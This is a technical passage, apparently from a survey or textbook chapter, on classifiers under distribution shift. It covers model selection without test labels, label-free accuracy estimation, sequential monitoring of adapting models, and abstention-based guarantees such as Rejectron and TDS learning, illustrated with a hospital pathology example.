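Comparing many models with the same labels is riskier. If ten settings are all 80% accurate and each is measured on 100 random labelled examples, the best-looking one could appear about 6 points better than it is, or less if the settings make similar mistakes. Hanneke and Kpotufe warn that choosing by accuracy on held-out test labels can also lose the benefit of a good training set, because the choice adds an error of around $1/\sqrt{n_{te}}$ for $n_{te}$ labels, or 10 points for 100 labels. One of their procedures keeps the rule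 learned from the training data unless the test labels show that it is clearly worse. A hospital could likewise keep its unadapted model unless the test labels show that it is clearly worse than an adapted one.

### Measuring accuracy

Labels from disagreements can't measure a model's overall accuracy. In the example, the adapted classifier is right on 60% of them, but it may be right on 80% or 95% of all patches. Measuring accuracy takes a random sample. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen patches have the right label, the 95% interval is

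$$0.80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} \approx 0.80 \pm 0.08.$$

Narrowing the confidence interval to ±2 points would take about 1,500 labels. The calculation assumes that patches are independent, so 100 patches from one slide would give an interval that is too narrow for the hospital as a whole.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, can narrow the interval using unlabelled inputs. Suppose a second model, the judge, guesses whether the classifier is right about each patch. Let $f(x) = 1$ if the judge guesses "right" and 0 otherwise, and let $c_i = 1$ if the classifier really is right about labelled patch $i$. With $N$ unlabelled and $n$ labelled patches, the estimated accuracy is

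$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x'_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(c_i - f(x_i)\big).$$

The first term is the judge's estimate, and the second corrects its average error. Suppose the judge predicts that the classifier is right on 88% of 10,000 unlabelled patches. On the 100 labelled patches, it predicts that the classifier is right on 87, but the classifier is right on only 80. The judge therefore overestimates accuracy by 7 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 81%.

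When $N$ is very large, the width of the interval depends on the variance of $c - f$ instead of the variance of $c$, which is 0.16 here. If the judge's two kinds of mistake are equally common, the variance of $c - f$ equals the judge's error rate, so the judge narrows the interval only if it is wrong about fewer than 16% of patches. A refined version multiplies $f$ by a factor estimated from the data, so that a weak judge has less influence. Its interval is $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ times as wide as the one from labels alone, where $r$ is the correlation between $f$ and $c$.

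| Judge's error rate | Interval from 100 labels alone | With the judge | With the judge, refined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±7.8 points | ±4.4 | ±4.2 |
| 10% | ±7.8 points | ±6.2 | ±5.7 |
| 20% | ±7.8 points | ±8.8 | ±7.3 |

The interval is valid for any kind of shift and any judge, as long as the labelled patches are a large enough random sample from the test distribution and the judge did not train on them. Without labels, the hospital would have had to trust the judge's estimate of 88%. A heavy stain could mislead the judge in the same way as the classifier, and the judge's guesses would then correlate only weakly with the truth. The interval from the refined version would still be valid, but barely narrower than the one from the pathologist's 100 labels alone.

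## Can one tell without test labels whether adaptation has worked?

Researchers who choose an adaptation method's learning rate or stopping point by its test accuracy are using test labels, even though papers on adaptation usually say that the learner has no access to them.

Researchers often use test labels to choose models. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences, 35 of which came with official code. In 30 of those 35, the code chose models using the full set of test labels. Six papers claimed to use one of three label-free rules, but the code for five of them used test labels. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, found that most papers on test-time adaptation list their final settings without explaining where these came from.

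### What honest selection costs

Musgrave and colleagues reran methods from 20 papers, giving each the same search over settings. Some of the reported progress disappeared even when they used test labels to choose the settings. Papers from 2021 had reported that the best method beat DANN by up to 20.3 points on one task in OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects. In the new runs, the largest gap was 7.9 points.

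Removing the test labels lowered accuracy by more than that. On 11 tasks, the best available model averaged about 83% accuracy, while the models chosen by two label-free rules averaged 68% to 69%. On the six tasks from Office31, another collection of object pictures, the better of these rules averaged 77.8%. The unadapted model averaged 81.3% on a different part of the same test data, so adapting and then choosing a model without test labels may have been worse than not adapting.

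Choosing a model without labels lowers accuracy less on medical images. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained more than 80,000 models with ten adaptation methods, covering 11 shifts between hospitals, patient groups or types of scan. They tried 13 rules for choosing a model without labels. The best model for each shift had an average balanced accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 78.2% for the model chosen by the best rule for that shift. A real user would do worse, because finding the best rule for each shift required test labels.

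Comparisons with the unadapted model need some care, because its accuracy also depends on when training stops. For one shift between two collections of brain scans, the unadapted model was 88.2% accurate when test labels determined the stopping point, but only 74% to 85% accurate when a label-free rule did. With five of the eight rules that Xiong and colleagues list as best for this shift, choosing from the whole pool of models gave a model 0.1 to 6.8 points more accurate than stopping the unadapted one by the same rule. With the other three, the chosen model was 1.0 to 3.8 points less accurate. Whether adaptation helped therefore depended on the choice of rule, which a user would have had to make without test labels.

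### What each selection rule assumes

The simplest rule is to keep the model that is most accurate on held-out training data. This assumes that higher accuracy on the training distribution goes with higher accuracy on the test distribution, which is often true for photographs but not for the tumour task. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) notes that models with the same accuracy at the training hospitals differ widely in accuracy at the new one. The rule is still good at catching collapse, because a model that labels every patch as tumour also does badly on patches from the training hospitals.

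Importance-weighted validation corrects the held-out errors for a change in the inputs. It gives each held-out example the weight $w(x)$ from the earlier section on known shifts, averages the weighted losses, and keeps the model with the lowest average. It assumes covariate shift, and it needs training examples wherever there are test inputs. Deep embedded validation, or DEV, calculates the weights from a network's features and then corrects the average for sampling noise:

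$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \ell_i + \eta\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i - 1\right), \qquad \eta = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w\ell, w)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)}.$$

Correct weights average 1 over the training distribution, so a different average in the sample indicates noise. But DEV divides by the variance of the weights, which makes its score unstable when the weights are all similar. On each of the 11 tasks in the experiments of Musgrave and colleagues, DEV chose a model that did no better than chance. It became usable only after they discarded models that were less than 98% as accurate as the unadapted one on the training distribution.

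Computing the weights from features can also fail after feature matching. If the network has swapped the features of healthy and tumour patches, as in the earlier counterexample, the two feature distributions can still match, and every weight is then 1. The weighted error then equals the error on old patches, which can be zero even when every prediction at the new hospital is wrong.

Reverse validation has a similar weakness. It pseudo-labels the test inputs with the adapted model, trains a second model to adapt from the test data back to the training data, and checks its predictions against the training labels. If the first model swapped the two classes, the second could swap them back and get a perfect score.

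Other rules look only at the test inputs. One scores a model by

$$H\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j\right) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} H(p_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the model's prediction for test input $j$ and $H$ is the entropy. The score is high when individual predictions are confident and the classes are about equally common among them. At a hospital where 20% of patches are tumour, a perfect and fully confident model scores 0.50. A model that confidently calls half of the patches tumour scores 0.69, so the rule prefers it, although it must be wrong about at least 30% of them.

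Soft neighbourhood density, or SND, gives higher scores to models whose features form dense groups. It measures how similar each test input's features are to those of every other input, turns the similarities into probabilities, and averages their entropy. SND fails if the network has put all the inputs into one group. On all 11 tasks in Musgrave and colleagues' experiments, SND chose a model at chance level, even after they had discarded models with low accuracy on the training distribution.

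Tuning on labelled data from a third distribution, as Sagawa and colleagues did, assumes that the two shifts are alike.

Cygert and colleagues compared several of these rules for test-time adaptation. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for a few of their combinations. "Consistency" selects the settings whose predictions change least when the images are altered. CIFAR-100-C is a version of CIFAR-10-C with 100 classes, and DomainNet-126 contains photographs, sketches and other kinds of picture.

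| Rule for choosing the settings | TENT, CIFAR-100-C | EATA, ImageNet-C | MEMO, ImageNet-C | TENT, DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.6 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 54.7 |
| All test labels | 60.2 | 36.0 | 25.0 | 52.2 |
| 100 test labels | 59.2 | 32.3 | 23.6 | 52.0 |
| Held-out training data | 59.9 | 28.9 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| A different labelled data set | 59.6 | 14.6 | 23.9 | 52.1 |
| Lowest entropy | 5.3 | 2.0 | 22.6 | 8.2 |
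| Consistency | 59.6 | 23.4 | 24.4 | 52.1 |
| SND | 40.8 | 19.3 | 23.4 | 49.9 |

Every rule worked for MEMO, presumably because it restores the original model after each image, so the harm from bad settings can't carry over to the next. EATA was the best of the three on ImageNet-C when its settings were chosen using test labels, but it lost 7 points when they were chosen using held-out training data and did worse than the unadapted model when they were chosen using another data set. On DomainNet-126, TENT did worse than the unadapted model even with the best of its candidate settings. A rule that only compares adapted models can't detect this, so the unadapted model should always be among the candidates.

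Longer streams made it harder to select settings. For TENT, settings from another data set were almost ideal on the CIFAR-100-C stream, but when Cygert and colleagues repeated the stream ten times, those settings gave 28.7% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for the best settings.

### Choosing a model under label shift

If the user knows that only class frequencies have changed, selection becomes much easier. A classifier's true-positive rate $t$ and true-negative rate $s$ then stay the same, and its accuracy at tumour prevalence $\pi$ is

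$$t\,\pi + s\,(1-\pi).$$

Suppose classifier A correctly identifies 90% of tumour patches and 80% of tumour-free patches, while classifier B correctly identifies 70% and 95%. When half of the patches are tumour, A is 85% accurate and B is 82.5% accurate, so a hospital using ordinary validation would choose A. When 20% are tumour, A is 82% accurate and B is 90% accurate. The hospital can estimate the tumour prevalence from unlabelled patches with the methods described earlier and switch to B.

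Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *Transductive Model Selection Under Prior Probability Shift*, turn this idea into a general procedure. They train a classifier for every combination of settings and keep them all. When a batch of test inputs arrives, they estimate each classifier's accuracy on that batch and use the one with the highest estimate to label it, so different batches may get different classifiers.

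They tested it on more than two dozen data sets, drawing 1,000 batches of 100 inputs from each, with random class frequencies. Average accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 74.5% for choosing once using held-out training data. The gain came from batches whose class frequencies were very different from those in training. On a wine-quality data set, however, accuracy fell from 42.3% to 34.9%.

Many of the candidate classifiers were trained with different class weights, so some of the gain may come from switching to weights that suit the batch. Adjusting a single classifier's outputs to the batch's class frequencies, as Saerens and colleagues do, could achieve much the same, but Volpi and colleagues did not compare against it.

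The procedure also depends on the shift being label shift. In the earlier example with 34% positive calls, A's estimated accuracy is 82% whether tumours have become rarer or A has begun to miss them, but in the second case its real accuracy is 64%.

### No estimator works for every shift

Choosing a model only requires ranking the candidates, but a hospital also needs to estimate the best one's accuracy to know whether it is good enough to use.

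Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that estimating a classifier's accuracy without test labels is in general as hard as finding the best classifier. Suppose a learner knows the training distribution and the distribution of test inputs exactly. It can determine the test accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if its assumptions about the shift leave a single possible $P_{te}(y \mid x)$, from which it could also work out the best label for every input. So no estimator is correct for every kind of shift.

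In the clinic example from the first section, a classifier that tells every coughing patient they don't have pneumonia has an error rate of 1%, 34% or 0.7% on these patients, depending on why coughing has increased, but any estimator will return the same number in all three cases. Estimators may still do well on the shifts that occur in practice, but experiments are needed to test this.

### Estimates from confidence

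A model's average confidence is an obvious estimate of its accuracy, but networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, or ATC, which counts how many predictions are confident enough:

1. Calibrate the classifier on held-out training data and measure its error rate there.
2. Find a confidence threshold such that the share of held-out inputs below it equals this error rate.
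3. Run the classifier on the unlabelled test inputs.
4. Take the share of test inputs below the threshold as the estimated error rate.

For example, if the classifier is wrong about 10% of held-out patches, and 10% of all held-out patches have a confidence below 0.75, the threshold is 0.75. If 25% of the new hospital's patches fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The version that did best in most tests uses the entropy of each prediction instead of the highest probability.

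The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for models without adaptation. Living-17 has 17 classes of living things. In its second row, the test images show subtypes of these classes that were absent from the training data.

| Test data | Average confidence | Importance weighting | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
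| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Land use from satellites | 12.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC had the smallest gap in every row, but its average gap of 11 points on new subtypes is too large for most decisions. Its average gap was 18 points on a similar data set of non-living things.

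Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading one, if the shift changes only how often the misleading feature agrees with the label. If the reliable feature's values also shift, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

The darkness example shows how wrong ATC's estimate can be. The classifier is wrong about 0.2% of training patches, so ATC's threshold marks only patches very close to the boundary as doubtful. If a heavier stain adds 1.5 to every score and the classes are equally common, the true error rate rises to 12%, but ATC estimates 5%. If the stain adds 4, the classifier calls nearly everything tumour and is wrong half the time, but ATC estimates an error rate of 0.1% because hardly any patches lie near the boundary.

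### Estimates from disagreement

Another method is to train two networks on the same data from different random starting points, then use how often they disagree on the test inputs as an estimate of either network's error rate.

This works if networks trained this way are well calibrated as a group. Suppose 80% of such networks would classify a certain kind of patch as tumour, and 80% of those patches really are tumour. A randomly chosen network is wrong about such a patch with probability $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, and two randomly chosen networks disagree about it with the same probability.

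If both networks learn the colour rule, their predictions never differ, so the estimated error is zero even if the rule misclassifies 30% of the patches. Such networks tend to learn the same easy feature, so shared mistakes are likely. These mistakes may also explain the 17.9-point gap on product reviews.

Baek and colleagues use disagreement less directly. They compared hundreds of networks on both training and test distributions after putting accuracies on a probit scale, which applies $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For many shifts, the networks' test accuracies then lay almost exactly on a line when plotted against their training accuracies. The rate at which pairs of networks agreed followed nearly the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels. This suggests the following procedure:

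1. Collect several networks and measure how often each pair agrees on held-out training inputs and on test inputs.
2. Fit a line to these agreement rates on the probit scale, which gives a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$.
3. Check that the points lie close to the line.
4. Measure a network's accuracy on held-out training data, and estimate its test accuracy as

$$\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{training accuracy}) + b\big).$$

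For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, agreement gave a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on clear photographs should therefore reach about 88.3% in fog. The line through the actual accuracies, which requires test labels, gives 87.4%.

Where the linear relationship held, Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most 2 points. It didn't hold on the tumour task, where training accuracy explained only 26% of the variation in test accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement. Users can at least tell from the poor fit that they shouldn't trust the estimate.

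A good fit is less informative than a poor one. In Baek and colleagues' experiments, agreement followed a line whenever accuracy did, but this pattern has only been observed in neural networks, not proved. Other kinds of model, such as random forests, don't show the same match between the two lines. Agreement rates also don't depend on the test labels, so concept shift could make the accuracy estimate wrong without changing the agreement line. The method also needs several networks, and a hospital may have received only one.

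### A bound from a critic

An upper limit on the error can be more useful than an estimate if mistakes are costly. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derive one by searching for a plausible rule that contradicts the classifier as much as possible. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two rules as

$$\Delta(h, h') = P_{te}\big(h(x) \neq h'(x)\big) - P_{tr}\big(h(x) \neq h'(x)\big).$$

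If $h'$ is the true labelling $y^*$, the two probabilities are the error rates of $h$, so $e_{te}(h) = e_{tr}(h) + \Delta(h, y^*)$. The last term is unknown without test labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the discrepancy of a second classifier, the critic:

1. Train the critic to agree with $h$ on training inputs and disagree with it on test inputs.
2. Measure how much more often the two disagree on fresh test inputs than on fresh training inputs.
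3. Add this difference to the classifier's error rate on held-out training data, with an allowance for sampling error.

The result is a valid upper bound if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling. In the earlier example, a critic trained to disagree with the colour rule could find the shape rule, which contradicts it on 30% of the test patches and none of the training patches. The bound is then 30%, which holds whichever rule is right.

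Unlike the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, this one considers only rules that disagree with the classifier in use, so it is usually much tighter. It also replaces the $\lambda$ term with the assumption about the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this assumption is mild because nobody chose the true labels to disagree with the classifier, whereas the critic is trained to do so. They report that the bounds held across a wide range of benchmarks.

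The bound depends heavily on how flexible the critic is. A critic that could tell the hospitals apart 91% of the time could copy the classifier wherever it recognised an old patch and contradict it elsewhere, which would raise the bound to at least 82%. A critic that is too weak or badly trained may miss the worst plausible rule. If it contradicts the colour rule on only 10% of the test patches, the bound is 10%, but the true error may be 30%. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) studies this second problem. A network can't train on a direct count of disagreements, so the critic minimises a substitute loss. The paper points out that a poor substitute makes the bound look tighter while making it less likely to hold.

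### How adaptation spoils the signals

Most of the evidence for these estimators comes from models that have never trained on the test inputs. Adaptation trains the model on those inputs, often by optimising the same quantity that an estimator measures.

Suppose 25% of the test patches fall below ATC's threshold, so ATC correctly estimates the classifier's accuracy at 75%. Entropy minimisation then moves half of those patches above the threshold without changing any predicted labels. The estimate rises to 87.5%, but the true accuracy is still 75%. Recalculating the threshold for the adapted model helps only if adaptation has raised confidence by as much on held-out training patches.

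Collapse is the extreme case, and it explains why selecting the settings with the lowest entropy left TENT with 5.3% accuracy. Two copies of a model that have collapsed to the same class also agree on every input, so the error rate estimated from their disagreement is zero.

Cygert and colleagues found that a selection rule did badly when it relied on the same quantity that the adaptation method optimised. AdaContrast, for example, trains a model to give consistent predictions for altered copies of an image. Choosing its settings by consistency gave 38.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, while choosing them by SND gave 64.4%, which matched the best available. For methods that minimise entropy, consistency was usually a good rule. Pairing a method with a signal it doesn't optimise worked fairly well on ordinary streams but could still select a degenerate model on longer ones.

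After adaptation, agreement between models can remain a more reliable guide to accuracy than confidence because it depends only on the predicted labels. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), Kim, Sun and colleagues report that adapting a collection of models often strengthened the linear relationship between their accuracy on the original and shifted data, and the corresponding relationship for agreement, even for corruptions where both had been weak. A user could therefore fit the agreement line to models adapted with different settings and choose the one with the highest estimated accuracy. The line must be fitted to the adapted models because one fitted to the unadapted models may no longer apply.

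*AETTA* (2024) estimates accuracy with only one adapted model. It compares the model's predictions with those it makes when dropout randomly switches off parts of the network, and uses their disagreement to estimate the error. Because a collapsed model would make the same predictions with or without dropout, the method also includes a correction for failed adaptation.

### Raising an alarm during use

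A model that keeps adapting may become useless within months, so a single estimate of its accuracy isn't enough. But checking an ordinary confidence interval every week raises the overall chance of a false alarm. Sequential tests allow for this by widening the interval.

Suppose a pathologist labels 100 random patches a week. After $t$ weeks there are $n_t$ labels, and the model's average error on them is $\hat e_t$. The hospital can calculate

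$$L_t = \hat e_t - \sqrt{\frac{\log\big(t(t+1)/\delta\big)}{2\,n_t}}$$

and raise an alarm if $L_t$ exceeds the error rate it is willing to accept. The probability that $L_t$ is ever above the true average error so far is at most $\delta$, however long the checks continue. This remains true if the model changes from week to week, provided that each week's labelled patches are a fresh random sample.

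With $\delta = 0.05$, the allowance is about 6 points after ten weeks. If the hospital accepts an error rate of 15%, and the model's error rate is 10% for nine weeks and then 50%, the alarm comes in the fourth bad week. The earlier good results delay it because the test uses the average error rate over the whole period. A test on recent weeks alone would react faster but have fewer labels.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend sequential tests to adapting models when there are no test labels. Such a test needs something observable in place of the errors. One possibility is to flag each prediction whose uncertainty is above a fixed threshold. Whatever the shift,

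$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{share flagged} - \text{share flagged but right}.$$

If 6% of held-out training patches were flagged but right, and the model now flags 30% of the new patches, its error rate is at least 24%, assuming that the 6% has not increased. It can increase if the new patches are harder to judge but the model still gets them right, which would cause a false alarm. A collapsed model is certain of everything, so it flags nothing, the lower limit on its error falls to zero or below, and the hospital gets no warning of the collapse.

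Comparing the adapted model with a frozen copy of the original avoids this, because adaptation can't change the frozen copy. Wherever the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so

$$e_{te}(\text{adapted}) \ge \text{disagreement} - e_{te}(\text{unadapted}).$$

If the original model is wrong about at most 20% of the new patches and the two models disagree on 50%, the adapted model is wrong about at least 30%. But the hospital has to assume the 20%, and if the original model is actually wrong about half of the patches, the same disagreement could mean that adaptation has corrected every mistake.

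## What can be guaranteed when the shift may be anything?

The impossibility theorems show that no guarantee can cover every shift if the classifier has to label every input. Guarantees become possible if the classifier may abstain and the true labelling rule stays the same. "Any shift" in this section therefore means any change in the inputs. The results below don't cover concept shift, which a different stain can also cause.

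### Limiting errors and rejections together

A classifier that always abstains makes no errors, so a useful guarantee must also limit abstention. This limit can't apply directly to the test inputs, because if every test patch comes from an organ absent from the training slides, the classifier should reject them all. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) therefore limits how often the classifier rejects inputs from the training distribution.

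They call this PQ learning, after the training distribution $P$ and the test distribution $Q$. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and returns a rule $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it is willing to label. Whatever the two input distributions are, the learner must ensure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that

$$P_{tr}(x \notin S) + P_{te}\big(x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \neq f(x)\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

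Here $f$ is the true labelling rule, which must belong to the set $H$ of candidate rules.

Limiting rejections in training also limits them on test inputs, to an extent that depends on the shift:

$$P_{te}(x \notin S) \le P_{tr}(x \notin S) + TV.$$

$TV$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. If a classifier can tell two hospitals' patches apart 91% of the time, as in an earlier example, the distance is at least 0.82, so the bound would allow the learner to reject 82% of the new hospital's patches.

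The bound is less severe when the shift only makes some familiar kinds of input more common. In the earlier geriatric example, patients over 80 made up 10% of the training examples and 91% of the test patients, which gives a distance of 0.81. But no kind of patient was more than 9.1 times as common in the test data as in the training data. A learner that rejects 1% of training patients can therefore reject at most 9.1% of the geriatric hospital's patients.

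### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for rules that fit the training data as well as $h$ does but contradict it on many test inputs:

1. Fit a rule $h$ to the labelled training examples, and start by accepting every input.
2. Among the rules that agree with $h$ on all $n$ training inputs, find the rule $c$ that disagrees with $h$ on the most accepted test inputs.
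3. If they disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, and return to step 2.

An ordinary training algorithm can carry out step 2 if it always finds the rule with the fewest errors. It trains on an artificial data set containing each training input $n+1$ times with the label $h$ gives it, and each accepted test input once with the opposite label. Rosenfeld and Garg use a similar critic to bound a classifier's error, but Rejectron uses the disagreements to decide where to abstain.

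Suppose $h$ is the colour rule from the earlier example and $\varepsilon$ is 5%. Of 1,000 test patches, 300 have dark, round nuclei. The shape rule agrees with the colour rule on every training patch but contradicts it on these 300, or 30% of the test set, so Rejectron rejects them. In the next round, suppose that among the rules that agree with the colour rule on the training patches, the one that contradicts it most often on the 700 accepted patches is based on the size of the nuclei. It does so on 20 patches, or 2% of the test set, which is below $\varepsilon$, so Rejectron stops. If the size rule is the true one, the accepted patches contain 20 errors. If the colour rule is the true one, the 300 rejections were unnecessary, but no one could have known this from the data.

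The true rule $f$ is always among the possible competitors because it fits the training data. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs it accepts, $f$ would disagree with it on those inputs and Rejectron would not have stopped. Rejectron never rejects a training input, since every competitor agrees with $h$ there. Each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. This limit keeps the rejected region simple enough that new inputs from the training distribution rarely fall into it.

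With $n$ training examples, $n$ test inputs and a set of rules with VC dimension $v$, the guarantee is

$$P_{te}(\text{accepted and wrong}) \le 2\varepsilon^*, \qquad P_{tr}(\text{rejected}) \le \varepsilon^*, \qquad \varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8v \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

Under the same assumptions, ordinary supervised learning without a shift has an error of about $v/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the square root is a substantial loss. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable for some sets of rules, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs. The guarantees weaken further when no candidate rule fits the labels perfectly. If the best rule may be wrong on 2% of inputs in each distribution, no learner can guarantee that both rates stay below 5%.

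The test inputs are necessary even though they have no labels. Suppose a disease is present when a blood value lies in a certain interval, and no training patient has the disease. The interval could then lie in any gap between the training patients' values. A learner that abstained in every gap would abstain for nearly everyone. If it has the test values, the learner can abstain only in gaps that contain more than, say, ten test patients. It calls everyone else healthy and makes at most ten mistakes, because the interval fits inside a single gap.

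Abstentions can also be unfair. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a classifier may reject mostly people from groups that were rare in the training data, and they consider it better in such cases to collect more varied data.

### Abstaining at a fixed price

Users often know roughly what an abstention costs, such as a pathologist's time. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge 1 for an error and a fixed price $\alpha$ for an abstention. ("OOD" means out of distribution.) The learner chooses a probability $a_j$ of abstaining on each of $m$ test inputs by solving

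$$\min_{a}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(a_j\,\alpha + (1-a_j)\,\mathbf{1}\big[h(x'_j) \neq g(x'_j)\big]\Big),$$

where $g$ ranges over all the rules that fit the training data. The learner can compute everything in this expression, so it can prepare for the worst rule that might be true without knowing either distribution.

If an abstention counts as 0.1 of an error, abstaining on the 300 dark, round patches adds an average loss of 0.03 per test patch. Labelling them with the colour rule could add 0.3, and tossing a coin for each would add 0.15 on average.

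Abstaining wherever two well-fitting rules disagree would be a mistake. Suppose 100 rules fit the training data, and each contradicts $h$ on a different 1% of the test patches. Every patch's label is then uncertain, but at most one of these rules can be true. Labelling every patch with $h$ therefore gives a loss of at most 0.01, while abstaining on all of them gives a loss of 0.1.

Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected loss is at most

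$$\alpha\, TV + \frac{2v \log_2 3n}{n}.$$

The shift adds the first term, and the second is close to the error without a shift. The table compares the two guarantees for linear rules over nine features, which have $v = 10$. The PQ figures hold with 95% probability.

| Training examples, and as many test inputs | Rejectron: test inputs accepted and wrong | Rejectron: training-like inputs rejected | Fixed price: expected loss beyond $\alpha\,TV$ |
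|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | at most 57% | at most 29% | at most 0.03 |
| 600,000 | at most 8.7% | at most 4.3% | at most 0.0007 |

With 10,000 examples, the PQ guarantee allows more errors than a coin toss would make. The guarantee for a fixed abstention penalty is much better because it limits only the combined loss from errors and abstentions on the test inputs, with no separate limit on rejections in training. However, this bound still depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty is 0.5 per abstention and the distance between two hospitals' data is 0.82, the bound on the loss is at least 0.41.

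### Accepting or refusing the whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a simpler decision, in which the learner either accepts the whole test set or refuses it. In this model, called TDS learning, the learner must do two things with high probability:

- If it accepts, it must return a rule with a test error of at most $\varepsilon$.
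- If the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it must accept.

Acceptance is a certificate, which the label-free accuracy estimates in the previous section couldn't provide. In principle, a learner could use the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound to decide whether to accept. But all known ways of computing it take exponential time, even for halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold.

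Klivans and colleagues found faster methods for training inputs with a simple known distribution, such as a normal distribution. Their most general method compares moments, which are averages of products of features:

1. Average every product of up to $k$ features over the test inputs.
2. Refuse the test set if any average differs noticeably from its value in training.
3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training labels, and use its sign to classify the test inputs.

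The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the averages match, two polynomials that are close on training inputs are also close on test inputs. The method works when two low-degree polynomials enclose the true rule, one from above and one from below, with a small average squared gap between them.

The computation required rises steeply with $k$. With 100 features and $k = 4$, there are about 4.6 million averages to compare. For some sets of rules, certifying the result takes much longer than learning the rule. One example is monotone rules over yes-or-no symptoms, in which an extra symptom never changes the diagnosis from disease to healthy. With $d$ symptoms, ordinary learning takes time that grows roughly like $2^{\sqrt d}$, but any TDS learner needs time that grows like $2^{d}$.

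### Learners that tolerate harmless shifts

By definition, a TDS learner must accept when the input distribution hasn't changed, but it may refuse every other test set, including one from a hospital whose patients are slightly older. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that comparing moments can lead a learner to refuse test sets that have barely changed. If a feature has mean 0 and variance 1, changing its value to 1,000 in one test input in every 10,000 raises the variance to about 101.

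Goel and colleagues replace the comparison with a one-sided check, looking for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs. If they find one, they remove the inputs on which it takes extreme values and search again. Each cut removes many more test inputs than training inputs, so the learner still rejects few training-like inputs. This method produces TDS learners that accept whenever the total variation distance is at most about $\varepsilon$. For halfspaces, decision trees and some other simple rules, it also produced the first PQ learners whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features. These results again assume a simple training distribution.

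*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, May 2026) extended this to many more kinds of rule. Its method also compares averages of polynomials, but takes them separately over the inputs that the learned classifier labels 1 and those it labels 0. These separate averages are called Chow parameters. Separating the two groups means the method needs only a small average gap between the enclosing polynomials, whereas the earlier methods needed a small average squared gap.

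They give an example of a harmless shift that defeats an exact comparison. The training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the test inputs between 0 and 1. The classifier returns 1 for anything above 0, which is half of the training inputs and all of the test inputs. A learner that rejects few training inputs must accept almost all of the test inputs, so it can't make these two fractions match. But no test input is more than twice as common as in training, so the test error is at most twice the training error. The new method allows for such a factor and doesn't need to reject anything here.

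The running time can improve greatly. For example, DNF formulas are rules in "or of ands" form, such as "dark and irregular, or large and crowded". For a formula with $s$ "and" terms over $d$ yes-or-no features, the exponent of $d$ in the running time falls from roughly $\sqrt{s}$ to $\log^2 s$ if all combinations of feature values are equally common in training.

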